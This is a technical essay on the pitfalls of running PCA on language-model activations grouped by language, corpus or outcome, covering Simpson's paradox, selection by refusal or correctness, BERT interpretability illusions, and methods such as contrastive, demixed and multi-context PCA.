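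Suppose a company wants to flag unusual prompts sent to a chat model that receives both English and Japanese. The company should fit the PCA axes to both languages together, in roughly the proportions it expects. A researcher who asks whether the model has a politeness axis should fit each language separately, because differences between the languages would otherwise obscure differences in politeness. In the earlier 20-dimensional example, the merged plot and the two separate plots were all accurate, but a plot made for one question can mislead when used to answer another.

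Deciding whether to split the inputs is harder when the claim is about why two features are correlated. Statisticians have debated this problem, known as Simpson's paradox, for decades, and most now settle it by asking what causes what.

### Common causes and common effects

In Simpson's medical example, the separate tables for men and women give the sensible answer. In his card example, two unrelated properties became associated once a special rule divided the deck, and the combined table gives the sensible answer. As Pearl explains in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (2013), the two examples have different causal structures. Gender influenced both who took the treatment and who recovered, whereas the division of the deck depended on both properties of the cards.

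Under Pearl's back-door criterion, splitting on a property Z gives the correct effect of X on Y when Z is not a consequence of X and blocks every path between X and Y that starts with an arrow into X. A common cause (X ← Z → Y) creates such a path, and splitting on Z blocks it. If Z is instead a common effect (X → Z ← Y), it creates an association between X and Y only when the inputs are split on it.

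| Role of the grouping property | Example with activations | Split on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause of both features | the dataset a prompt comes from, which affects its formality and its length | yes |
| Step between the two features | a middle-layer feature through which perceived harm leads to refusal | not to measure the whole effect |
| Common effect of both features | whether the model refused | no |

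Deciding which row applies requires knowledge from outside the data, because a common cause and an intermediate step can produce exactly the same probabilities, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Researchers who study neural networks have more of this knowledge than most epidemiologists. They know that the prompt comes before the activations and earlier layers before later ones, and they can change an activation and observe the effect.

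Splitting on Z can be wrong even when Z comes before X. Pearl gives an example in which Z is the effect of two hidden causes, one of which affects X and the other Y. Splitting prompts by benchmark can cause the same problem. If a benchmark's makers kept only questions that earlier models got wrong, some are there because they are difficult and others because they are badly worded. Whether a question is in the benchmark is then partly an effect of the features under study. Within the benchmark, difficulty and bad wording will be negatively related even if they are unrelated among questions in general.

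Even a correct split may not produce one answer. Teng and Lin (2026), in *De-paradox Tree*, distinguish two reasons why merged and separate results disagree. Either the groups agree with each other and the merged result is misleading because a common cause is unevenly distributed, or the relationship itself differs between groups. Truth directions that change with polarity are an example of the second, so a researcher should report the affirmative and negated results separately, or state that a merged direction is an average.

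Teng and Lin's algorithm looks for such groups automatically, but it assumes that none of the variables the user supplies as candidates for splitting is a common effect. The user has to make that causal judgement before running it.

### Splitting by whether the model refused

Suppose prompts vary in two features, how harmful the request is (x) and how strongly the developer's instructions urge caution (y). Both are visible in the activations at the last token of the prompt. Across all prompts, x and y are independent and normally distributed, each with a variance of 1. The model refuses whenever x + y exceeds a threshold.

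To "control for" refusal, the researcher runs PCA separately on the refused prompts and on the rest. The table shows the results for these two coordinates.

| Prompts analysed | Correlation of x and y | Variance explained by PC1 |
|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 0 | 50% (no preferred direction) |
| Refused, when the model refuses 10% | −0.71 | 86% |
| Answered, when the model refuses 10% | −0.17 | 58% |
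| Either group, when the model refuses 50% | −0.47 | 73% |

The split alone creates the negative correlation. The model refuses a fairly harmless request only when the instructions are strict, so within the refused prompts, PC1 runs from harmful requests with lax instructions to harmless requests with strict ones. A researcher might conclude that the model represents harm and caution as opposites, although they are independent across all prompts and both push the model towards refusal.

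The split itself creates a negative correlation in both groups, so finding the same pattern in each doesn't make it more trustworthy. Refused prompts have higher means on both features, which makes the between-group term in Robinson's identity positive, and this term exactly cancels the negative within-group term.

The size of the effect depends on how the two features combine. Suppose instead that a prompt has to pass two independent checks, one for harm and one for caution, and the model refuses if it fails either. Then x and y remain unrelated among answered prompts, and the association appears only among refused ones. Pearl's example of two coins works the same way. If we know that at least one coin landed tails and then learn that the first landed heads, the second must have landed tails.

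The example is invented, but its causal order is realistic. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes harm-related features upstream of refusal features in Gemma and Llama models.

Splitting by refusal is still reasonable for some purposes. A researcher who wants to know what kinds of request a model refuses should look at refused prompts, and −0.71 describes those prompts accurately. Refusal plays a different role if the activations come from the reply instead of the prompt. Once the model has begun to apologise, the wording of the apology affects many features at once, so refusal becomes a common cause of the measured features. Because refusal is also still an effect of the prompt, both the merged and the split analysis may give the wrong answer.

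Filtering inputs by an outcome means splitting on it and discarding one group. For example, some studies of reasoning analyse only the problems that the model originally answered correctly. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, 2026) measured how this filter affects a test of whether a model's written reasoning determines its answer. The test edits a step in an arithmetic problem and checks whether the answer changes as it should. On 1,000 problems given to the model GLM-5.3, the filter raised the score by 7.4 percentage points, and it also raised the scores of the three other model deployments tested.

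The size of the increase follows from an identity that needs no causal assumptions:

score after filtering − score on all inputs = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

A is 1 if the answer changed appropriately, and C is 1 if the original answer was correct. If a model gets 60% of problems right and responds properly to the edit in 90% of those and 70% of the others, the overall score is 82% and the filtered score is 90%. The identity also holds when A is a coordinate of an activation, in which case it gives how far the filter moves the mean activation along that coordinate.

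About 43% of the gap in GLM-5.3 came from differences in the number of operations per problem, since results tended to be better on both measures for problems with fewer operations. The rest is unexplained. Pan and Pan's causal model also includes a common-effect path like the one in the refusal example, in which a model can reach the right answer either by reasoning or by a shortcut. They detected no shortcuts in the main experiments, so the 7.4 points show that filtering matters but are not evidence for that path.

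Studies of activations use similar filters. Lu and colleagues, for example, averaged activations only over replies that a judge model rated as playing the role well enough. If theatrical replies passed more often than restrained ones, the role averages would have shifted toward theatrical replies.

### Patterns found in a single corpus

The opposite danger is to treat one group's pattern as general. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) gives the classic example. BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018, and its base version represents a text with 768 numbers, or neurons, at each token position. The researchers ran 624,712 sentences from four corpora through it: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and novels. They then read the ten sentences in each corpus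 that activated a given neuron most strongly.

Neuron 221 seemed to have a clear meaning in each corpus. The Quora sentences that activated it most asked about the meaning of songs. Those from the question-answering passages began with dates and described events, and those from the novels described characters taking objects out of pockets and briefcases. Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across the four corpora for the neurons they examined.

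The study had two controls, random directions in the activation space and randomly drawn sentences. Annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether these were top sentences or a random draw. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons, 82% of the sets from random directions, and 14% of the randomly drawn sets. Random directions were therefore as easy to interpret as neurons. The figure of 2.5 is approximate because the sample included only 25 sets from neurons across four corpora, but the difference between 82% and 14% is much too large to be due to chance.

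Much of the explanation is that the corpora occupy separate regions of the activation space, which a linear classifier could tell apart with high accuracy. The sentences furthest along a given direction are therefore in a different place for each of the four corpora. BERT also puts similar sentences near each other, so the sentences at each of those places resemble one another whatever the direction means. Bolukbasi and colleagues add that people tend to see patterns. Some of their annotators found one in nearly every set, and others in little more than half.

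This matters for PCA because researchers name a component by reading the inputs at its two ends. Neuron 221 was the same coordinate in all four corpora, and only the sentences changed. Stratified PCA also changes the axis, so a name based on one corpus is even less likely to fit another.

### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a model could represent a concept:

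- A global concept has a direction that works everywhere. From any starting point, moving along it leads to more sentences with the concept.
- A dataset-level concept also has a direction, but it works only in the region that one dataset occupies.
- A local concept has no direction. Sentences about mathematics, for example, might form clusters without becoming steadily more common along any line.

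They looked for the first two by sorting the sentences of each corpus into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and checking whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from one group to the next. Within a single corpus, it did for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with the 1.7% expected from random orderings. The frequency rose steadily in all four corpora for only 0.8% of pairs, and fell steadily in all four for another 0.8%.

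If trends in the four corpora were unrelated, only about 0.06% of pairs would rise in all four or fall in all four, so some directions do seem to be global. Most trends did not repeat, which suggests that dataset-level directions are common. But the test is strict, so it probably exaggerates how common they are. A word that occurs 100 times in a corpus appears only about 20 times in each of the five groups, so chance variation can easily break a real but gentle trend.

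Work on newer models gives some support for the distinction. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) divided the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B into up to 32,000 regions, each with its own centre and ten directions of variation. In one Llama region, about films, the directions separated genres, and in another, centred on the word "National", they separated the contexts in which the word appears. These directions resemble dataset-level concepts, although the regions came from the activations rather than from the names of corpora.

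The method would divide any set of activations into regions, so the division itself proves little. The steering results are better evidence. In most settings, moving activations towards the centre of a region steered the models more effectively than using features from sparse autoencoders, which are global directions. This does not rule out global directions, since Ying and colleagues found both general and domain-specific truth directions in one model.

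Similar average interpretability scores on two text collections do not show that sparse autoencoder features mean the same thing in both. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) compared two large collections and found that many features of Gemma 2 9B were less active on the second, while those that were active remained about as interpretable. But the neurons in BERT were also interpretable in each corpus, and their interpretations still differed from one corpus to another.

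*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) shows that components computed from one kind of input can also miss what a model uses on another. The researchers trained small models to match nested brackets, then simplified the vectors that control attention using singular value decomposition, a close relative of PCA. Four dimensions were enough to preserve nearly all the model's predictions on bracket patterns like those in its training data. On new patterns, the full model was still almost perfect, but the simplified version often gave different predictions. The discarded dimensions had looked unimportant only because the model hardly used them on familiar patterns.

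### Too few inputs in a group

Splitting a collection also leaves fewer inputs in each group, and PCA needs many inputs when activations have thousands of dimensions. The standard result applies to normally distributed data with variance λ along one true direction and variance 1 along every other. Let γ be the number of dimensions divided by the number of inputs, and θ the angle between the PC1 that a researcher computes and the true direction. When both numbers are large, as *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) sets out,

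cos²θ = (1 − γ/(λ − 1)²) / (1 + γ/(λ − 1)) if λ > 1 + √γ, and 0 otherwise.

Below the threshold, PC1 is at right angles to the true direction and consists of noise. With a fixed number of inputs, the change is gradual, and PC1 becomes more likely to miss the true direction as the noise grows. The table applies the formula to activations with 4,096 dimensions.

| True variance along the main direction | Angle of PC1 from it, 200 inputs | Angle of PC1 from it, 2,000 inputs |
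|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90° | 41° |
| 10 | 61° | 27° |
| 50 | 33° | 12° |

If a researcher splits 2,000 prompts into ten topics of 200 and fits PCA to each, a direction with five times the variance of any other no longer shows up in PC1. This is hard to detect from PC1's computed variance, which with 200 inputs is 33 when the true variance is 10 and about 31 when there is no real direction at all. A PC1 that reflects no real direction may still look meaningful, since annotators found patterns at the ends of random directions 82% of the time.

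The table shows a pessimistic case, because real activations do not vary equally in all directions. The activations that Ying and colleagues studied varied mainly along fewer than 100 directions. If activations varied along only 100 dimensions, PC1 computed from 200 inputs would be within about 14 degrees of a direction with a variance of 10. The risk therefore depends on both the ratio of inputs to dimensions and how widely the remaining variance is spread across directions.

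Components from separate fits can also be hard to compare even when each fit is good. *Jointly-hic*, a genomics study, applied PCA to maps of which parts of the genome touch each other in different cell types. Separate fits explained slightly more variance in their own cells than a joint fit did, and the components covered similar subspaces, but their order was inconsistent and their signs were arbitrary. For example, PC2 in embryonic stem cells was closer to PC3 in heart muscle cells than to PC2 in heart muscle cells. Someone who compared only the PC2 plots could have mistaken what was mainly a change of order for a biological difference.

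### Groups chosen after seeing the data

So far the groups have been defined by properties such as language or corpus, which exist before the analysis. A researcher can also try several divisions and keep the one with the clearest pattern, or group the activations with a clustering algorithm and compare the cluster averages. Huang proves that when researchers can choose the groups with complete freedom, the correlation between group means provides no evidence about individual inputs.

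The theorem assumes a continuous population, so that a group can contain any fraction of it, and two measurements with finite variance and no exact linear relationship. Under these assumptions, the inputs can be divided into three or more groups of any chosen sizes so that the group means have any correlation from −1 to +1, whatever the correlation between individual inputs. With two groups, the correlation between the means can only be −1 or +1.

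The proof starts with groups that all have the population's mean. It then makes inputs slightly more or less likely to join each group, depending on their measurements, which shifts the group means in any chosen directions. Three means can form a triangle of any shape around the overall mean, and the correlation depends on the triangle's shape but not its size.

A collection of 1,000 prompts is not continuous, so the theorem doesn't apply to it exactly, but a finite collection can still come close to the theorem's result. In Huang's simulated map, the correlation between individual points was +0.35. Huang grouped the same 400 small areas into 20 connected zones in different ways and obtained correlations between zone means from −0.95 to +1.00.

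Regression has a similar weakness. In a blog post, the interpretability researcher Jiahai Feng shows that in the regression y = βx + αz, replacing the control variable z with z + 2(β/α)x changes the coefficient of x from β to −β without changing the fit. The new control variable is partly made of x, so it fails the causal criterion. Feng notes that in interpretability it is often very unclear which variables to control for, because a network's internal quantities determine one another.

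Researchers can detect some manufactured correlations by computing the share of variance that lies between groups. The triangle of group means can be very small, so a correlation of +1 may describe differences that account for almost none of the variation between inputs. A plot of group averages does not show this share, so it has to be computed from the individual activations.

The theorem depends on the freedom to fit the groups to the data, and fixing the groups in advance removes that freedom. Huang proves that when zones are drawn independently of the data, the correlation stays within limits set by how the two variables are related at different spatial scales. The proof concerns maps whose statistical properties are the same everywhere, so it does not directly apply to prompts, which have no such geography. But a researcher who decides to split the prompts by language before running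 the model cannot have tailored the split to the activations, as may happen when a split is chosen from dozens of attempts.

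## Which methods analyse several groups without mixing them up?

Once researchers have defined the groups, they can do more than merge them or plot each one separately. The methods below differ in whether they keep the within-group covariance, the between-group covariance or both, and in how they compare the groups.

### Subtracting each group's mean

To study what varies within groups, a researcher can take the same number of inputs from each, subtract each group's own mean, merge the results and run PCA. With k groups, this finds the eigenvectors of

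C_W = (1/k) Σ C_g

which is the within-group covariance with equal weights. In the earlier example with English and Japanese means at (2, −2) and (−2, 2), PC1 is then (1, 1) whatever the proportion of Japanese prompts, whereas the pooled PC1 switched direction at 5.3%.

Centring can also remove part of the concept under study. Suppose polite and rude prompts are 4 units apart, and 90% of the English prompts but only 10% of the Japanese ones are polite. With equal numbers of prompts in each language, politeness adds 4 to the pooled variance, and 2.56 of this comes from the difference between the language means. Subtracting each language's mean therefore removes 64% of the variance due to politeness.

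Groups with equal numbers of activations can still have unequal influence on C_W. If the Japanese activations have four times the variance of the English ones, they contribute 80% of the total variance in C_W. Dividing each group's activations by the square root of their total variance corrects this, but opposite patterns in different groups can still cancel.

Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DECODESHARE*, used this kind of centring to look for directions that a model uses across many tasks. They recorded activations while models generated replies to 128 prompts per benchmark, cut every task to the same number of activations, subtracted each task's mean and ran a joint PCA. For each task t and component i, they then computed

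r_ti = v_ti / Σ_j v_tj

where v_ti is the variance of that task's activations along the component, and the sum runs over all the components they kept. A component counted as shared only if its share was at least 0.1% in every task. This excludes components that reach the top of the list because of one task with a large variance.

Removing the shared components while Llama-2-7B generated its reply lowered its multiple-choice accuracy from 44.1% to 28.5%. This removed 32 of the 4,096 dimensions at layer 10. Removing other subspaces, matched for size and for how much of the activation they contained, had little effect. Across seven benchmarks, accuracy fell by an average of 19.5 percentage points when the shared directions came from activations during the reply, but hardly changed when they came from the last token of the prompt.

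PCA found the directions in centred activations, but the removal subtracted the full projection of the uncentred activation, including its mean. The damage may therefore come partly from losing a constant that the model depends on, rather than information that varies between inputs. Shao and colleagues' result on an arithmetic benchmark supports this explanation. Putting back the missing component from a different question corrected the model's answers about as often as putting back the original, so the component can't contain much that is specific to the question.

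Srivastav avoided this problem when removing the language axis. With μ as the mean activation and d as the axis, the formula was

h′ = h − ((h − μ) · d) d

which sets the coordinate along d to its average instead of zero. Repeating the *DECODESHARE* experiment with this formula would show how much of the drop in accuracy comes from the constant.

### PCA on group means and conditional averages

PCA on the group means, as in the maps of emotions and personas, keeps only the between-group covariance, which centring each group removes. It needs many inputs per group, because the average of a small sample is noisy and the noise adds up over thousands of dimensions. If each of 2,000 dimensions has a variance of 1 within groups, two groups with identical true means will have sample means about √(2 × 2,000/100) = 6.3 units apart when each group contains 100 inputs. With 10,000 inputs each, the distance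 falls to 0.63. Researchers can check whether noise affects the map by splitting every group in half and seeing whether both halves give the same map.

Researchers can also average activations by experimental condition. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026), models played a game with four buttons. One button showed red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player pressed buttons for up to 15 rounds and then had to name the biased one. The study examined how the activations of gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, moved between the options from round to round. PCA on individual games would have mixed this movement with differences between the games.

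They therefore averaged the layer 1 activations over all games in which the model made the same choice in the same round. With 16 rounds (15 presses and the final answer) and four choices, this gave 64 rows for each of two levels of reasoning effort. Four components explained 64% of the variance at low effort and 61% at high effort, compared with the 6% expected from 64 unrelated rows.

In Guiomar and colleagues' example game, the evidence switched from button C to button A around round 11. With high effort, the activations moved from the average for C to the average for A by round 14, but with low effort they stayed near the average for C throughout. They measured these distances in all 2,880 dimensions, so the result doesn't depend on the plot.

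The design suits the question because it keeps only the round and the choice. But 50 games at each level leave about 12 per average, and fewer for buttons the model chose less often. The choice also depends on the evidence in the game, so games in which the model chose A tend to contain more evidence for A, and the averages reflect both the choice and the evidence. The activations came from the last five tokens of the model's written reasoning, and one published example ends by naming the chosen button. The averages at such an early layer might therefore separate by the letter in the text.

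A further test was meant to check whether such shared features explained the result. Probes trained to predict the choice at one level of effort had an R² near zero at the other, and Guiomar and colleagues conclude that each level has its own choice subspace. However, R² also drops sharply if the two levels have different mean activations, even when the same directions encode the choice at both. Subtracting each level's mean before the test would distinguish these explanations.

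### Separate bases and principal angles

Separate PCAs can give similar subspaces but order the components differently, as in the genomics study of cell types. Suppose PC1 is politeness and PC2 is subject matter in English, and the order is reversed in Japanese. The two PC1s are then at right angles, even though both plots show the same plane.

Principal angles compare whole subspaces instead. If the columns of U are the first r components of one group and the columns of V are the first r components of the other, the singular values of UᵀV are the cosines of the principal angles. The largest is the highest cosine between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The next is the highest cosine among directions at right angles to that pair, and so on. In the example with politeness and subject matter, both cosines are 1. The order and signs of the components don't affect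 the result.

These cosines should be compared with the overlap expected by chance. Shao and colleagues prove that a random k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space captures, on average, k/d of a vector's squared length. With k = 1, the average squared cosine between two random directions is 1/d, so a typical cosine is about 1/√d. Larger subspaces overlap more by chance, as these approximate values for 4,096 dimensions show.

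| Dimensions in each subspace | Typical cosine by chance | Largest cosine by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.30 |

This baseline is too low for activations, which vary much more in some directions than in others. If most of their variation lies in a 100-dimensional subspace, two unrelated directions in that subspace will typically have a cosine of about 0.1, not 0.016. A better baseline is to shuffle the group labels, which gives two random groups of the original sizes, and compute the angles again. This shows how similar the subspaces look when the groups differ only by chance.

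Shuffling also guards against the opposite error, where small groups can look different even though they are the same. In the earlier calculation with 4,096 dimensions and 200 inputs, PC1 was about 61 degrees from the true direction, which had ten times the variance of any other. Two such groups with the same true direction would have PC1s about 77 degrees apart, because each PC1 deviates from it in a different direction.

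### Four bases for language

Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared four ways of choosing directions from the same collection of texts. They used maths problems in eleven languages and four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and computed these bases at each layer:

- Language means: the main directions that separate the eleven languages' average activations.
- Translations: PCA after subtracting, for each problem, the mean activation over its eleven versions, and scaling every remainder to length one.
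- Unlabelled PCA: PCA on all the activations merged, without using the languages or matching the translations.
- Random: directions with no connection to the data.

To measure how much of the effect of translation a basis U captured, they computed ‖Uᵀv‖²/‖v‖², where v is the difference between the activations for two versions of a problem. They fitted ten directions on one collection of problems and tested them on another. At the middle layer where this ratio was lowest, it was 24% to 45% for the language means and 30% to 46% for the translation basis, depending on the model.

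Unlabelled PCA captured less than the translation basis in all four models, but more than the language means in two of them (26.5% against 24.0%, and 34.6% against 32.8%). We would expect this from the decomposition of covariance, because the eleven languages were equally common. The differences between them therefore made up a large part of the pooled covariance, and PCA could find them without labels. Ten random directions captured 0.28% in Qwen2.5-7B, which matches k/d (10/3,584).

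Punglia and colleagues then removed each basis and tested a probe they had already trained to recognise the language. The table shows the probe's accuracy at one middle layer of each model. Guessing would give about 9%.

| Model | Language means removed | Translation basis removed | Unlabelled PCA removed | Random basis removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.7% | 44.1% | 36.4% | 100% |
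| Qwen3-8B | 24.3% | 29.6% | 18.6% | 100% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 94.6% | 92.5% | 99.2% | 100% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 33.7% | 49.4% | 29.1% | 100% |

New probes trained on the altered activations were at least 99.7% accurate in every setting, so the language could still be identified from what remained. The old probes' accuracy dropped in three of the models because they relied on the removed directions.

A likely reason is that the language means came from a different set of problems. Ten directions can contain every difference between eleven means, so removing the directions computed from the test problems themselves would have made their eleven means identical and left a linear probe almost nothing to use. Removing directions computed from other problems leaves small differences between the means, which are enough for a probe in thousands of dimensions.

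Punglia and colleagues also changed the activations of Qwen2.5-7B as it solved 250 problems in each language. They tried 37 versions of this change, all using the language means or the translation basis. Most versions weakened the language directions in the middle layers and strengthened them in the last eight. The table shows the version with the most correct answers and the version with the most answers that were both correct and in the question's language. Both used the language means.

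| Intervention | Correct | In the right language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8% | 99.8% | 62.6% |
| Ten directions, half strength | 65.8% | 80.6% | 53.8% |
| One direction, full strength | 64.5% | 99.3% | 64.2% |

The most accurate version often worked by switching replies to another language. Replacing the worked examples in the prompt with Chinese ones had a similar effect without changing the activations. It raised accuracy by 3.4 points across nine other languages but lowered the share of replies in the right language by 95 points. Length may also explain some of the gains, because a reply in a language that needs fewer tokens is more likely to reach its answer within the 512-token limit. Without any intervention, 79% of the Telugu replies reached that limit.

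The 1.6-point gain from the single direction is tentative, because Punglia and colleagues chose that direction as the best of 37 on the same problems they used to measure the gain. They did not run these generation tests with unlabelled PCA or random directions, so the gain may not be specific to directions computed from language labels.

### Common, contrastive and demixed PCA

Some methods fit one model to all the groups and estimate how the groups differ. Bernhard Flury introduced common principal components in 1984. The method assumes that every group has the same axes but a different amount of variance along each:

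C_g = V D_g Vᵀ

The columns of V are the shared axes, which are at right angles to each other, and D_g contains group g's variances along them. This solves the problem of correlations that cancel. Pooled PCA found no preferred direction in the earlier example, where the correlation was +0.8 in English and −0.8 in Japanese. The shared axes in that example are (1, 1) and (1, −1), with variances of 1.8 and 0.2 in English and 0.2 and 1.8 in Japanese.

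*Multi-context principal component analysis* (Wang, Bhate and colleagues, 2026) points out that this assumption holds only if the groups' covariance matrices commute, meaning that the order in which they are multiplied makes no difference. If one group's axes are rotated slightly relative to another's, the method returns compromise axes that fit neither group exactly.

Contrastive PCA, which Abid and colleagues published in 2018, compares a target group with a background group. It takes the leading eigenvectors of

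C_target − α C_background

where α controls how strongly to penalise variation that also occurs in the background. Suppose the target is a set of polite and rude prompts on many subjects, with a variance of 9 due to subject matter and 5 along the politeness direction. The background is a set of neutral prompts on the same subjects, with variances of 9 and 1. Ordinary PCA puts subject matter first. Contrastive PCA puts politeness first once 5 − α exceeds 9 − 9α, which happens when α is greater than 0.5.

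The method fails if the concept also varies in the background data, because the subtraction then removes it. With a very large α, the method selects directions along which the background hardly varies, even if the target hardly varies there either. Schouten and Bloem's method for truth and polarity also subtracts one covariance matrix from another, but its design of four matched statements determines what cancels.

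Demixed PCA, developed by Kobak and colleagues for recordings of neurons, uses several labels at once. It averages the data in stages to separate the part that depends on each label from the part that depends on their combination. For each part X_φ, it then finds a decoder D_φ and an encoder F_φ that minimise

‖X_φ − F_φ D_φ X‖²

where X is the full data. The decoder reduces an activation to a few coordinates, and the encoder reconstructs the chosen part from them. Applied to true and false statements with and without "not", the method would produce a part for truth, a part for polarity and a part for their combination, corresponding to t_G, the difference between the dataset means, and t_P.

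Demixed PCA requires examples of every combination of labels. If all the negated statements in a set are false, no method can separate negation from falsehood. When each label has only two values, each part that demixed PCA separates out is just a difference of means, so the method is most useful for labels with many values, such as the round of a game.

### Factors shared by some of the groups

Common principal components apply to all the groups, and contrastive PCA compares only two. Multi-context PCA, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, looks for directions that matter in any subset of the groups, without the researcher having to specify which. It approximates each group's covariance matrix as

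C_g ≈ Σ_j b_gj a_j a_jᵀ

Each a_j is a direction of length one that all the groups share, and b_gj is its weight in group g. The weights are variances, so they can't be negative, and a weight of zero means the group doesn't vary along that direction. The directions don't have to be at right angles.

Suppose a model represents politeness and formality along directions 60 degrees apart, and the two vary independently. In English, politeness has a variance of 4 and formality a variance of 1. In Japanese, the variances are swapped. PC1 is then 7 degrees from the politeness direction in English and 7 degrees from the formality direction in Japanese. In the merged data, PC1 lies halfway between the two directions, 30 degrees from each. Multi-context PCA recovers both directions exactly, because no other pair fits both covariance matrices.

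This works only because the ratio of politeness variance to formality variance differs between the languages. If politeness had four times the variance of formality in both, infinitely many other pairs of directions would fit equally well. Wang and colleagues prove that the solution is unique when the directions are linearly independent and no two of them have proportional weights across the groups. A researcher therefore needs groups that differ in the relative variances of the factors.

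The algorithm has four steps.

1. Subtract each group's mean and compute its covariance matrix.
2. Stack the matrices into a three-dimensional table, or tensor.
3. Find the directions a_j one at a time. The algorithm uses a singular value decomposition to narrow the search, then repeated multiplication to converge on a direction, and removes each direction before looking for the next.
4. Keep the directions fixed and find the non-negative weights that best reproduce the covariance matrices.

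The researcher has to choose the number of directions. Wang and colleagues usually take the largest number for which runs from different random starting points agree. In simulations with 50 groups and 60 true directions, the other two accurate methods they tested took 30 and 300 times as long as their algorithm.

The language-model example uses BERT's activations for the word "human" in sentences from nineteenth-century books. The sentences were divided into science and fiction and into 20-year periods, and ten directions were fitted. Most directions had large weights in only science or only fiction, but two had large weights in both. One ran from sentences that question human nature to sentences that take it for granted, and had a high weight in fiction before it did in science. The other ran from humans as natural objects, alongside geology and geography, to humans as holders of rights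 and relationships, and appeared in science before fiction.

Wang and colleagues interpret this as a debate that moved between fiction and science, with Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* starting its second stage. The evidence for that history is thin. They named the directions by reading the sentences at either end. With the same method, even random directions in BERT looked meaningful to Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators. The highest-scoring work on the second direction was an 1859 article by Thomas Henry Huxley about Darwin's theory, which supports Wang and colleagues' interpretation but is only one text.

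They also report that PCA didn't find the two directions, whether it was run on the merged sentences or on science and fiction separately. But they compared each direction with one principal component at a time. A direction can lie entirely within the space spanned by the first 50 components without matching any single one, so a fairer test would measure how much of each direction the 50 components capture together.

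The weights measure how much each group varies along a direction. A high weight in fiction means that fictional sentences differ from each other along that direction, but doesn't show which end they lean towards. The weights can reveal differences between groups that don't appear in their averages. In data on lung tumours, Wang and colleagues found a direction along which the cells of patients with advanced cancer varied more, although their average position was no different.

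With thousands of dimensions, the tensor becomes very large. Wang and colleagues first reduced their gene data with pooled PCA, to 400 components in the two cancer studies. This is practical, but pooled PCA can discard a direction that matters only in a small group.

### Choosing a method

Methods based only on covariance can't detect a reversed direction. If politeness lies along v in English and along −v in Japanese, the two covariance matrices can be identical, because vvᵀ doesn't change when v changes sign. The principal angle between the two axes is also zero. Researchers need labels to find the reversal. They can then compute a difference of means in one language and check its AUROC in the other, as with the affirmative and negated statements.

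| Research question | Method | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| What varies within the groups? | Subtract each group's mean, run a joint PCA, then check each group's share of the variance | The concept is unevenly spread over the groups, or opposite patterns cancel |
| What distinguishes the groups? | PCA on group means, or pooled PCA with labels to choose the component | There are few inputs per group, or the groups differ in several ways at once |
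| How do activations change over steps or choices? | PCA on conditional averages | There are few inputs per condition, or the condition is an outcome |
| Do two groups vary in the same subspace? | Separate PCAs and principal angles, with shuffled labels as a baseline | The groups are too small to estimate their components |
| Do the same axes matter by different amounts in each group? | Common principal components | The groups' axes differ, or aren't at right angles |
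| What varies in one group but not in another? | Contrastive PCA | The background also varies in the concept, or the result depends on α |
| What depends on each label, and what on their combination? | Demixed PCA | Some combinations of labels are missing |
| Which directions do only some of the groups share? | Multi-context PCA | Factors have proportional weights across the groups, or the number of directions is wrong |
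| Does a concept keep its direction and sign across groups? | A difference of means or probe from one group, tested on the others | The labels mean different things in different groups |

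## What should a paper report before reading structure from a plot?

Readers could catch most of the errors in the earlier examples if papers reported a few extra numbers, but no common standard requires this. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, point out that research on the internals of neural networks has no widely enforced rules for checking experiments. They recommend minimal guidelines but warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour.

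The table lists seven checks for a PCA plot of activations. The checks marked as proposals follow from the calculations in earlier sections and have not yet been tested in practice.

| Check | Error it catches | Cost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the inputs, groups, centring and token choice | A result that depends on an unstated choice | A page of documentation | Established, often incomplete |
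| Give the between-group share of each plotted component | Mistaking a difference between groups for a concept | Seconds, if the groups have labels | Established in genomics, a proposal for activations |
| Refit without each group, and with equal shares | An axis that depends on one group or on group sizes | One extra PCA per group | Proposal, based on standard resampling |
| Project new inputs onto the original axes | A pattern that holds only for the original inputs | Running the model on new inputs | In occasional use |
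| Compare with shuffled data and random networks | Structure due to chance, or to the words alone | Minutes for shuffling, hours for networks | Established; shuffling within groups is a proposal |
| Measure separation in all dimensions | Missing a difference that the plot hides | Labels and held-out inputs | Established |
| Fix groups and contrasts in advance | Picking the split with the clearest pattern | Planning time | Established in medicine, recent in this field |

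### An account of the inputs

A paper should report where its inputs came from, which groups they fall into and how large each group is. It should also give the prompt template, the layer, the token positions, and any filtering, centring or rescaling. Excluding even a few tokens can greatly change the result. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports PCA on the activations of every token in a set of texts. In GPT-2, PC1 explained 96.7% of the variance over all 9,811 tokens, but only 3.9% without the first token of each text, although first tokens were at most 1.3% of the total. In Pythia-160M, excluding the first tokens lowered the figure only from 92.4% to 88.2%. Because the effect differs this much between models, readers have no general rule for correcting for the choice of tokens, so the paper has to state it.

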